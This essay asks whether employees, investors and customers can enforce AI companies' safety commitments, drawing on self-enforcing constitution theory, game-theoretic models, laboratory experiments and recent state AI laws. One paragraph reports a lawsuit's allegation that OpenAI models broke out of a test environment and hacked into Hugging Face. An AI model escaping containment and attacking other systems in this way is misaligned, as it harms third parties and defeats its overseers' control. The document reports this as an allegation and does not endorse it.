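# Can employees, investors and customers enforce an AI company's safety commitments? Self-enforcing constitution theory applied to firms

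## Safety commitments without an outside enforcer

A safety commitment is an AI company's public promise about how it will limit, test, secure or pause its systems. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and other frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, have made many such promises. For most of the time since, no court or regulator has been ready to enforce them. Political theorists have long studied a similar problem in states, where a constitution limits a ruler who commands the army and the police. Some argue that a constitution binds a ruler only when citizens can coordinate to punish violations. If they are right, employees, investors and customers might be able to bind a company in the same way.

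Each company publishes its most detailed commitments in its safety framework. Many have an if-then form, in which the company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises a precaution if a model has it. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can give expert-level help to someone building a biological weapon until safeguards block that help. The company gives up little when it makes such a promise, because no model yet meets the condition. The promise becomes harder to keep when a model crosses the threshold and a rival may be only weeks behind. By default, the company also runs the test and interprets the result.

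Ordinary contract law offers little help because a court enforces a contract at the request of a party to it, and a safety framework on a company's website usually has no second party. Promises to governments have not been much more enforceable. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures of this kind carry no penalties and that nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

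Wang and colleagues then tried to monitor compliance themselves. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The figures are now old, and a zero does not prove a broken promise, since a company may guard its weights well and publish nothing about how. But this means that outsiders who might want to punish a violation could not tell whether a company had kept its word.

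### What the law now enforces

California was the first US state to give these frameworks legal force. Its Senate Bill 53 (reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already begun to publish frameworks voluntarily. The statute made this practice compulsory and enforceable by a fine.

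New York and Illinois have since adopted the same design with later starting dates. The table is based on the comparison in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. One example of a "critical safety incident" is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
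|---|---|---|---|
| Company must follow its own framework from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

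In late 2026, California's duty to follow a framework is the only one of the three requirements in force. New York is preparing for its start date, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Illinois audit goes furthest on paper because it lets someone outside the company examine it, but the auditor will measure each company against its "own standards", in the words of NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

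Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice turns these duties into a written safety framework, but companies choose whether to sign the code.

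Much remains voluntary. California's statute lists the subjects a framework must address, including capability thresholds and the precautions that follow from them, but lets the company decide what those thresholds and precautions are. It sets no threshold of dangerous capability and requires no pause when a model crosses one. It usually doesn't cover promises unrelated to managing catastrophic risk, such as a pledge to refuse certain military work. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the duty applies, though fines for several violations could add up. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under the statute, so an employee, investor or customer who catches a company ignoring its framework cannot use the statute to make it comply. Illinois likewise gives private parties no right to sue.

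Federal policy has leaned against outside enforcement. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that promises "robust internal controls".

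The state can still take AI companies to court. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), describes the claims as public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. They centre on an attack in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. These are still allegations. If the suit succeeds, it will show that general law can be used against a company that endangers or misleads the public. That would be valuable, but it would still fall short of making a company keep a particular promise.

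### Breach and revision

A company can get out of a commitment by breaching it or by revising it. A breach is conduct that violates a commitment still in force. A revision is a change the company makes to the text, by its own procedure, so that later conduct no longer violates it. The two pose quite different problems for anyone thinking of punishing the company, though newspapers tend to report both as a broken promise.

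Showing that a company has broken a safety commitment requires evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported one accusation of breach from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and the group said it had not done so. This claim is unusually easy to check because outsiders can see whether a document has been published. If the commitment concerns how thoroughly a company tests a model, or who can access its weights, the evidence is inside the company and outsiders need an employee to disclose it. Once the facts are known, the breach is easy to argue because the company wrote the standard itself.

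When a company revises its safety framework, the change is public, but people may disagree about whether it weakens the commitment. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the section sets no test that the justification must pass. A company may have an honest reason to revise, such as finding that a threshold measures the wrong thing or that a safeguard is useless. Employees, investors and customers therefore cannot punish every revision without also punishing corrections, or forgive every revision without giving up the commitment. They have to agree that a particular change is a retreat before the new text becomes the standard by which everyone judges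 the company.

The statutes may even make revision more attractive, because a company that expects to miss a promise can avoid a fine by changing the text first and explaining why. This is only an inference from the incentives, but it suggests that as the government gets better at catching breaches, resisting revisions will depend more on people outside it.

### The constitutional puzzle

A ruler with enough power to enforce a constitution also has enough power to ignore it. Adding a guardian, such as a constitutional court, doesn't solve this problem, because the ruler controls the soldiers and something must still make the ruler obey the court. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) quotes the political scientist Catalina Smulovitz, who traced the central problem of the rule of law to the "difficulties subjects have in making those who rule obey the law". Yet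 rulers have obeyed some constitutions for generations, so something other than the text must make them comply. An AI company is in much the same position as the ruler, because it writes, interprets, applies and amends its own safety framework.

The coordination answer starts from the fact that a ruler needs soldiers to obey him, officials to turn up for work and subjects to pay their taxes. He can punish one person who stops cooperating, but he falls if enough people stop at the same time, so each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. A constitution can help by setting limits in advance, so that everyone treats a breach as the signal to resist. A ruler who foresees this keeps to the limits, even though nobody above him enforces them. The two main versions of the idea are Barry Weingast's model of citizens who police a ruler and Russell Hardin's account of constitutions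 as conventions.

Both versions use terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. In a coordination game, each person's best action depends on what the others do, and there is more than one stable outcome. For example, when a phone call drops, either caller can ring back as long as the other waits, but if both ring, neither gets through. A focal point is an option that people converge on because each expects the others to notice it and choose it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both walk to the big clock. A convention is a pattern of behavior that each person follows because the others follow it and anyone would be worse off deviating alone, as with driving on the right-hand side of the road.

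An arrangement is self-enforcing when each party does best by complying, given what it expects the others to do, without an outside enforcer. Two neighbours who take turns driving their children to school have such an arrangement if each knows that skipping a turn would end the lifts. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Everyone in an office may have heard privately that the manager is leaving and still wonder who else has heard. An announcement at a staff meeting makes the news common knowledge. Resistance to a ruler needs a similar public signal, because a person who will act only with others has to know that they have seen the violation too.

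Hadfield and Weingast give reasons to think that legal order can exist in practice without a central enforcer. They cite ancient Athens, medieval Iceland and the merchant communities of medieval Europe, where ordinary people sustained legal order through penalties such as refusing to deal with an offender. In their model, this works only if the rules are clear, open and stable. A company's safety commitments may not meet that condition, because the company can word them vaguely and rewrite them every year. Hadfield and Weingast also concede that they cannot yet explain how to build such an order where none exists.

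### Employees, investors and customers

An AI company needs the cooperation of its employees, investors and customers. Employees can resign, refuse particular tasks or disclose any breach they know about. Investors can withhold new money and, if their shares carry votes, their support for management. Customers can move to a competitor. The credibility of each threat depends on the outside option, which is what the person or firm would get by leaving, such as a job offer from a rival.

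California gives employees some protection for speaking up, but this protection does little to help coordination. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, bars a developer from retaliating against staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the statute. It covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the Attorney General will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. A regulator can therefore learn of a breach that coworkers and customers may never hear about.

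Acting together is hard even when the facts are public. Each person or group has a belief threshold, the lowest probability of others joining a challenge that makes it worthwhile to join too. An engineer with an offer from a rival company can join even if others probably won't, while a colleague who would lose a work visa by resigning wants to be nearly certain that others will. Management can exploit such differences through divide and conquer, a ruler's strategy of harming one group while rewarding another so that they do not resist together. For example, dropping a promise to delay risky releases might dismay the safety researchers and please the investors.

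The theory also assumes that citizens defend a constitution because it protects them. A safety commitment mostly protects strangers, and employees and investors may hold shares that gain value if the company drops it. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter opposing the board, which held the power to enforce the company's mission. The cases therefore need to be examined both for whether employees, investors and customers can act together and for whether, if they can, they will defend the commitment.

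## Weingast's model of citizens who police a ruler, and its laboratory tests

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. Coordination is hard because a violation that ruins one group may leave another untouched or even richer.

The model has three players: a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power. This applies to dictators as well as elected governments. Weingast had argued in *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform* (1994) that even repressive regimes need supporters, and that a group's power depends on how badly the regime needs it. A regime has to look after the supporters it can't survive without, but it can neglect any beyond the number it needs, and it usually treats its opponents as a source of tax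 revenue. In the model, the ruler can survive with either A or B, so neither group can restrain him alone.

The ruler moves first, either respecting both groups' rights or committing a transgression (violating those rights, for example by seizing property). Each group then chooses to acquiesce or to challenge him, without knowing what the other will choose. A group that challenges incurs a loss whether or not the challenge works. If both groups challenge, the transgression fails and the ruler loses power. If only one does, he stays in power and keeps what he took.

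### Why restraint and tyranny can both last

The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui assigned payoffs to this game so that they could test it with paid volunteers. In their version of Weingast's model, described in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), a ruler who leaves everyone alone gets 6 points and each group gets 8. A successful transgression takes 6 points from a group but gives the ruler only 3, because the seizure destroys half of what he takes. A group loses 1 point by challenging the ruler. The table gives the payoffs after the ruler has transgressed against both groups, in the order ruler, A, B.

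| | B acquiesces | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A acquiesces | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 2, 1 |
| A challenges | 12, 1, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose for now that the ruler must transgress against both groups or neither. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. If the ruler transgresses, A gets 2 by acquiescing, whatever B does. By challenging, A gets 1 if B acquiesces and 7 if B challenges, so A does whatever it expects B to do. The same is true of B. If the ruler expects both groups to acquiesce, he transgresses, because he gets 12 instead of 6. If he expects both to challenge, he leaves them alone, because he gets 6 instead of 0.

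The same game has two stable outcomes. In one, the ruler always transgresses and nobody resists, because each group expects that it would resist alone. In the other, the ruler never transgresses, because both groups would resist if he did. Societies with different outcomes can have identical laws, armies and values and differ only in what people expect of each other. The three players get 22 points in total under restraint and 16 under transgression, but no player chooses based on the total.

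Citizens are quiet in both outcomes, so an observer who sees no protest can't infer that they are unable to resist. A ruler who behaves well may never have tested whether they can.

### How sure a group must be

Group A will rarely be certain of what B will do. The minimum confidence it needs in order to challenge is its belief threshold, which a simple illustration can make exact. The symbols here are not Weingast's. Let d be the harm that the transgression does to A, which a successful challenge would undo. Let c be A's loss from challenging, whether or not the challenge succeeds, and let p be a further penalty if it fails, such as prison for A's leaders. Let q be the probability A assigns to B challenging.

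If A acquiesces, it loses d whatever B does, because B cannot win alone. If A challenges, it loses c when B joins and c + d + p when B doesn't. The expected loss from challenging is therefore c + (1 − q)(d + p). A should challenge if this is smaller than d, which rearranges to:

q > (c + p) / (d + p)

With d = 10, c = 2 and p = 6, the threshold is 8/16, or 0.5, so A should challenge if it thinks B is more likely than not to join. If the ruler raises p, the penalty for a failed challenge, to 30, the threshold rises to 0.8. With no penalty, it falls to 0.2. In Cason and Mui's game, d is 6, c is 1 and p is zero, so a group that has lost its 6 points should challenge if it thinks the chance that the other group will join is more than one in six. If c is as large as d, A has no reason to challenge, however confident it is that B will join.

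A ruler can therefore prevent resistance without making anyone content. He can raise p by punishing failed rebels harshly, or lower q by making it hard for the groups to learn each other's intentions. The groups' mistaken beliefs may also prevent resistance, because B's decision depends on its guess about A. If both groups are willing to fight but each wrongly believes the other is timid, neither will fight. Their willingness has to be common knowledge before either can rely on it.

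### Harming one group and paying the other

The ruler's prospects are much better when he can treat the groups differently. Suppose he takes 6 points from A, of which 3 survive the seizure, and gives 1 of those to B. The ruler now has 8 points, A has 2 and B has 9. If B acquiesces, it keeps its 9 points whatever A does. If B challenges, it gets 8 when A acquiesces and 7 when A challenges, so it always does best by acquiescing. A can work this out, so it acquiesces too, because a challenge would fail and A would lose another point.

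This is divide and conquer, and if the players meet only once, it eliminates the good equilibrium, in which the ruler leaves both groups alone. The ruler can get 8 points at no risk by picking a victim, while restraint gives him 6. Cason and Mui find three equilibria in the single-round game, leaving aside those in which players randomise. In one, the ruler transgresses against both groups because he expects neither to resist. In the other two, he picks A or B as the victim and shares the gain with the other group.

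The belief threshold does not help here because B has suffered no harm that a challenge could undo. Telling B that A will certainly resist does not make B more willing to join. B needs a reason to give up a gain, and if B cares only about its own points, no message from A can provide one.

B might, however, care about A or resent the ruler. Suppose, for illustration, that defeating the transgression is worth s extra points to B on principle. If B is certain that A will challenge, joining gives B 7 points instead of 9 before counting s, so B will join only if s is more than 2. If B thinks A is as likely to give up as to challenge, s must be more than 3. So even a beneficiary who objects on principle needs some confidence that the victim will challenge.

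### The shadow of later rounds

Weingast's solution to this trap is repeated interaction. If B will face the same ruler again next year, it has to consider what he'll do once B can no longer rely on A for help. In Cason and Mui's restatement of the argument, each group challenges every transgression, even one that harms only the other group, as long as the other group has always done the same. If either group ever acquiesces, the two groups stop cooperating for good and the ruler transgresses against both from then on.

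Consider B's choice when the ruler offers it a share of A's property. If B challenges, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later round, because the ruler backs off. If it acquiesces, it gets 9 now and 2 in every later round. It would be trading 6 points a round in the future for 2 points today. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a point that arrives next round. B should challenge if:

7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) > 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

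This holds whenever δ is greater than 1/4, so B doesn't have to be very patient. A ruler who understands B's reasoning won't make the offer.

Repetition makes restraint possible but not inevitable. If everyone expects the ruler to exploit A forever and both groups to put up with it, neither group gains by resisting alone and the ruler has no reason to stop.

Cason and Mui also point out that the ruler can remember who resisted. Suppose he exploits A in the first round and B helps A resist on principle. In the second round he makes B the victim and offers A the reward. If A helps B resist, the ruler has met joint resistance twice and gives up. If A takes the reward, B becomes the permanent victim and ends up worse off than if B had kept quiet at the start. B cannot be sure in advance which A will do. This counter-strategy, which Weingast's version leaves out, makes the beneficiary's decision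 considerably riskier than the 1/4 in the formula suggests.

### What a constitution adds

The citizens still need a way to settle on one of several stable outcomes. They also have to agree on what counts as a transgression, which the model has so far assumed they do. A landowner may see a new tax as theft, while a tenant thinks it's overdue. If A will fight only over taxes and B only over religion, the ruler can safely overstep in both areas, because he'll never face both groups at once.

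A constitution, or a pact between the leaders of rival groups, can serve as the focal point. Each group only has to expect the other to act on its list of transgressions, even if neither thinks the list is the best one.

*Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, by the economist Roger Myerson, illustrates a focal point with a game. Strangers with name tags sit in a circle, and each must secretly write down one person's name. If they all write the same name, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone walks in, puts a crown on one player's head and leaves. The crown changes none of the payoffs, but the players may well all write the name of the person wearing it, because each expects the others to.

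Myerson then changes the rules so that each player gets $100 every time anyone writes that player's name. Now everyone writes their own name, and even the largest crown won't change that. Constitutions are limited in the same way, because they can only help citizens settle on an outcome that their interests would already sustain. In a single round of divide and conquer, B does best by acquiescing whatever A does, so a text that declares A's rights sacred gives a selfish B no reason to defend them. If the groups will deal with each other for many years, their interests can sustain mutual defence, and the text can determine whether they settle on it.

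A second puzzle, which Myerson takes from the economist Kaushik Basu, bears on how people classify wrongs. The puzzle is why a visitor pays a taxi driver after getting out on an empty street. The driver could make a scene if she refused, but he could also make a scene in front of a pedestrian who had never been in his cab. Because the ride is over, each person stands to gain or lose the same amount from a quarrel in both cases, but only the passenger owes him a fare. If both people expect the driver to insist on his fare and the passenger to give way, neither gains by doing anything else. A shared idea of what is owed can therefore guide selfish people, provided each expects the other to follow it.

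Hadfield and Weingast argue that when ordinary people do the punishing, they need a common scheme for deciding which acts deserve punishment. Otherwise they will punish different things at different times. Custom can provide such a scheme, but for a community to have law in Hadfield and Weingast's sense, it also needs an institution that can state what the scheme contains and so change what people punish. Their model requires clear rules so that people apply the scheme in the same way. "No tax without a vote of Parliament" is clear because anyone can see whether there was a vote, whereas people can disagree about whether a ruler has governed "responsibly".

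*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) suggests why a ruler might help to create a standard for his own overthrow. A leader needs active supporters to win power, and they will hesitate to take risks for someone who can cheat them afterwards. On this view, he can recruit more of them, and so become stronger, if he gathers them in a court or council that could bring him down.

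### England in 1688

Weingast applies the model to the Glorious Revolution, in which the English replaced King James II and set new limits on the crown. In the 1680s, two rival parties, the Whigs and the Tories, disagreed about how far Parliament could limit the king. Charles II ruled without a Parliament from 1681. With Tory support, he drove Whigs out of town governments. In the model, the Whigs are the victims and the Tories are the beneficiaries.

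Charles's brother James, a Catholic, inherited the throne and the support of the Tories in 1685. He then removed Tory officials who would not go along with him and set aside the laws that barred Catholics from office. Both parties were now victims, and in 1688 leading men from both invited William of Orange, the Dutch leader married to James's daughter Mary, to intervene. William landed with an army, many of James's officers deserted, and James fled to France.

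The settlement that followed included a list of royal offences, which Parliament enacted in 1689 as the Bill of Rights. The king could no longer suspend laws, raise taxes or keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. For Weingast, the list mattered because it gave Whigs and Tories a common definition of transgression. They still disagreed about most things, but both had now declared it illegal for a king to tax without Parliament.

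The king also could not rewrite the list by himself. Douglass North and Weingast stress this point in an earlier article on the period, which PolicyEd summarises. A rule has very different effects when the sovereign can easily revise it than when he can't. AI companies are closer to Charles II than to the kings after 1689, because they can revise their own safety frameworks.

The Glorious Revolution fits the model's claim that a ruler falls when he harms both groups at once. It fits Weingast's repeated-game strategy less well. Under that strategy, the Tories, as beneficiaries, should have defended the Whigs in 1681 for fear of being next, but they joined the opposition only after James had harmed them too. William's army also helped remove James, a task the model assigns to citizens. Without it, the Whigs and Tories might have lost even if they had agreed perfectly about James.

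### The game in the laboratory

Historical cases rarely show what citizens would have done under different conditions, but Cason and Mui could vary the conditions in an experiment. They recruited students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia and had them play the game in groups of three for about 50 rounds, with the payoffs above. Each group had one leader and two "responders", who took the roles of A and B. The instructions used neutral language that didn't mention rulers or rights, and the students earned money for their points.

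Cason and Mui's first experiment, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007), studied groups that had no shared future. When the responders could not communicate, leaders refrained from transgressing only 7% of the time. When the responders could exchange non-binding messages about whether they planned to resist, this rose to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether they communicated before or after the leader's decision. Some of the students evidently cared about something besides their own points. If none had, the messages should have made no difference, because a selfish beneficiary has no reason to keep a promise to resist.

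The 2012 paper added repetition. It covers 522 people, including the students from earlier sessions that it uses for comparison. In some sessions the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds, and in others for eight rounds. In a third arrangement, the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after each round and broke up the groups if it landed on eight. In half of the main treatments, the responders could send each other a private message before deciding. The table shows the averages from round 21 onwards, when the students had learned the game. "Joint resistance" is the share of divide-and-conquer transgressions that both responders challenged.

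| How long groups stayed together | Leader transgressed, no messages | Leader transgressed, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die ended it | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Repetition alone reduced transgressions less than Weingast's argument might suggest. Only the fall over fifty rounds was clearly larger than chance would explain, and even there leaders transgressed two times out of three. Messages lowered the transgression rate in every row. Strangers who could communicate did about as well as long-term partners who couldn't. Combining repetition and messages worked best, though leaders in the most favourable condition still transgressed 44% of the time.

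Sessions varied widely around these averages. With fifty rounds and messages, leaders transgressed only 10% of the time in one session and 94% of the time in another. Some of this variation must be luck, because each session had so few people. It is also expected in a game with several stable outcomes, since groups with the same rules and payoffs can settle into very different ones.

When the leader harmed both responders in the first ten rounds, they challenged the leader together 69% of the time. Leaders learned from this, and after the tenth round more than 95% of transgressions had one victim and one beneficiary. The main obstacle to joint resistance was therefore the beneficiary, as the theory predicts.

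The messages support the same conclusion. Joint resistance followed less than 4% of the time when only the victim announced an intention to resist, and between 48% and 70% of the time when both the victim and the beneficiary did. The messages may not have caused all of this difference, because a student who promises to resist is probably more willing to do so in the first place. But the messages could still help by showing a victim whether the beneficiary was willing enough to be worth the risk, and fewer responders ended up challenging alone.

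Leaders did retaliate in the way Cason and Mui had feared, by more often choosing a beneficiary who had resisted as the next victim. To measure how much this threat mattered, the experimenters shuffled the responders' labels after every round in some of the eight-round sessions, so that the leader couldn't tell which of the two had helped the other. Beneficiaries then resisted 30.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% when the leader could identify them. Joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, without any messages. I think this is the experiments' clearest evidence about retaliation, because only the leader's ability to single someone out changed.

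In the 2007 experiment, responders wrote different messages when the leader could read them, and leaders used what they read to choose their victims. Cason and Mui conclude that leaders have good reason to make their subordinates' conversations visible. They suggest studying employers who monitor staff email for talk of union activity.

These experiments provide evidence about trust and divided interests, but they don't test the part of Weingast's theory about whether a written rule helps people who disagree about what counts as a violation. No group had anything like a constitution, and none needed one to recognise a transgression, because every student saw exactly what the leader had done and what it cost.

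### When voters are the beneficiaries

Elections offer a test outside the laboratory, since a politician who bends the rules usually does so to benefit his own party's voters. In *Democracy in America?*, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. They varied the candidates' parties and policies at random, and gave some of them an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party. Because these positions were assigned at random, the difference in support between candidates with and without one shows how much voters punished it.

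Voters didn't punish undemocratic candidates much. A candidate who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of the vote on average. When Graham and Svolik looked only at pairs of candidates whose parties and policies resembled those in real elections, the loss fell to about 3.5%. People with stronger attachments to a party were less willing to abandon its candidate over democratic principles.

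A loss of 3.5% can still decide a close race, and choices between imaginary candidates may not match real votes. But voting against one's own party is an easy form of resistance, because the ballot is secret and it takes no courage. If most people won't do even this when it would help the other party win, a clear rule and a visible violation are not enough to unite victims and beneficiaries.

### Free-riding inside a group

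Weingast's model treats each group as a single player, but a real group may contain thousands of people who decide separately. If a challenge to the ruler succeeds, even members who stayed at home benefit. Each member is therefore tempted to let the others take the risk, which economists call free-riding. Weingast wrote in 1994 that many regimes survive because their divided opponents can't overcome this problem.

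This objection is serious because free-riding can reverse the effect of confidence. In the two-group game, A becomes more willing to challenge the ruler as it grows surer that B will too, but a single citizen who is sure that a hundred thousand others will march may decide they don't need her.

The earlier illustration can show the difference. Let s be the probability that the challenge succeeds without her, and let π be the amount by which her joining raises that probability. As before, d is the harm, c the cost of joining and p the penalty for failure. She gains by joining if:

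π(d + p) > c + (1 − s)p

In the two-group game, neither group can win alone, so s is zero and π is the probability that the other group joins. The formula then gives the same threshold as before. For one person in a large crowd, π and the left-hand side are both close to zero, so she should stay at home however likely the challenge is to succeed.

The best reply is that people usually face this choice as members of unions, churches, professions and circles of friends, which can honour those who take part and shun those who don't. Suppose she would lose f in friendship or reputation by staying at home. If we ignore the tiny effect of her own participation, she should join if f is greater than c + (1 − s)p. With f = 3, c = 2 and p = 6, she should join if she thinks the challenge has more than a five-in-six chance of success. Her choice again depends on what she expects others to do, so the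 coordination problem is back, though she needs to be surer of success than a group did in the first example.

The reply works only where the pressure to take part outweighs what a person loses by doing so. If f were 1, she would stay at home even if she were certain of victory. Hadfield and Weingast agree that a legal order that relies on ordinary people must coordinate their efforts and also give them a reason to punish.

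In a later experiment, Cason and Mui repeated the game with a group in place of each individual player and found the same rates of resistance and of divide-and-conquer transgression. But each group acted as one decision-maker, so no member could opt out while the others resisted. The result suggests that groups don't play very differently from individuals once they have a way of deciding together, but the experiment didn't test how thousands of people would come to have one.

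Organisers can make protest easier by lowering p, the penalty for joining a protest that fails. Suppose someone collects signatures in secret and promises to publish them only if most of the group signs. If the organiser keeps the secret, a person who signs early does not risk exposure in a failed protest, so p falls close to zero. In the example with f = 3 and c = 2, she should then sign regardless of what she expects the others to do.

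## Hardin's account of constitutions as conventions

The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that constitutions usually last because people follow the rules that everyone else follows, and it is hard to move everyone to different rules at the same time. In Weingast's model, by contrast, a constitution restrains a ruler because citizens are ready to challenge him together. Hardin made his argument in the essay *Why a Constitution?* (1989) and developed it in *Liberalism, Constitutionalism, and Democracy* (1999) and *Social Yes; Contract No* (2014).

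### Why a constitution is not a contract

Hardin argued against social contract theory, which holds that citizens owe obedience to their government because they agreed to it. Two people who sign an ordinary contract can rely on it because a third party, usually the state, will enforce it. Hardin points out that a constitution has no such enforcer. Most people never agreed to it either. Nobody alive today ratified the US Constitution, and someone born under it can't reject it without leaving the country. Hardin drew on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought consent had little to do with how states began. *David Hume's Theory of the State* (2026) quotes his claim that almost all governments on record started in "usurpation or conquest, or both".

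Someone who breaks a contract breaks their word to the other party. If a constitution is not a contract, people need some other reason to comply with it. In *Interview with Russell Hardin* (Buarque and Lattman-Weltman, 2013), Hardin said that morality has a much smaller role if the contract model is wrong. He suggested "Conventionalism" as a more accurate name for the theory of how large societies hold together.

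Some philosophers still defend the social contract. *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* (Dietrich, 2014) takes up Locke's view that consent gives a state its right to make laws. But whether a government has a right to rule is a different question from why it lasts. A follower of Locke could accept that people obey for Hardin's reasons and still deny that their obedience gives the government a right to be obeyed.

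### Settling on one set of rules

Game theorists used to model political order as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Repeated play can sustain cooperation in this game, as it can in Weingast's model. Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, explain that Hardin thought this was not enough because there are many ways to cooperate and people have to settle on the same one.

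Their example uses two players who each get 2 points when both cooperate and 1 when neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose one player thinks they are supposed to cooperate in odd-numbered rounds and the other thinks even-numbered rounds. The first player cooperates in round one and gets nothing, and the same happens to the second in round two. Each retaliates against what looks like cheating, and from then on each gets 1 point a round. Both were willing to cooperate, and either schedule would have given them 2 points each every other round.

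A constitution can tell everyone which set of rules to follow. In the table, A prefers rule X and B prefers rule Y, but both would rather follow the same rule than different ones. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B follows X | B follows Y |
|---|---|---|
| A follows X | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A follows Y | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If each player chooses by tossing a coin, their choices match half the time and each averages 0.75 points, less than the 1 point B gets under X, A's favourite rule. Once B expects A to follow X, B does best by following it too, even though B prefers Y and never agreed to X. A convention therefore needs much less agreement in advance than a contract, because if enough people accept it, the rest will have an interest in going along.

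Some people involved in the transitions from communism took this view of their own constitutions. Calvert and Johnson cite a report that several people in Poland wanted to adopt any Western European constitution "and be done with it". In the late 1990s, László Sólyom, the president of Hungary's Constitutional Court, saw little reason to replace the country's supposedly provisional constitution, because it worked, people had accepted it, and the best moment to win support for a new one had passed.

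### Acquiescence

Hardin borrowed Hume's word "acquiescence" for this kind of going along. In the interview, he described consent as something active, such as signing the papers to sell a house, whereas a person can acquiesce merely by not fighting an arrangement. His example was the roughly 40% of Americans who don't vote in an election and then live with the result. He also compared citizens to modern shareholders, who receive their dividends and often know nothing about what the company is doing. That comparison gives reason to doubt that investors will police an AI company's promises.

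People who break a convention alone usually end up worse off, even if nobody punishes them. Suppose a voter believes elections should take place on Saturdays, so she goes to the polling station on the Saturday after everyone else has voted. She finds the door locked and can't vote. In Hardin's words, the structure of a convention "more or less automatically exacts costs" from someone who goes against it.

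These costs can keep people following rules that all of them would like to replace. To illustrate, let u be the value to one person of the present rules and v the value of better ones, provided that the others follow the same rules as she does. If they don't, either set is worth nothing to her. Let k be her cost of switching and q the probability that the others will switch. Staying is worth (1 − q)u on average, and switching is worth qv − k, so she should switch if:

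q > (u + k) / (u + v)

With u = 6, v = 8 and k = 1, the threshold is 7/14, or 0.5. Everyone would gain from moving together, since each would get 7 points after the switching cost, compared with 6 for staying. Yet each person stays unless she thinks the others are more likely than not to move. Even if the new rules were worth 20 points, she would need to believe there was about a 27% chance of the others moving. When nobody has proposed which rules to adopt and when, q may be close to zero, so the merits of the alternative hardly matter.

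### How this differs from Weingast

In Hardin's account, people keep to a constitution as long as they have no better alternative that they can reach together, so no one needs to organise punishment. Weingast's account, by contrast, requires citizens to notice a violation, agree that it is one and take a risk to oppose it.

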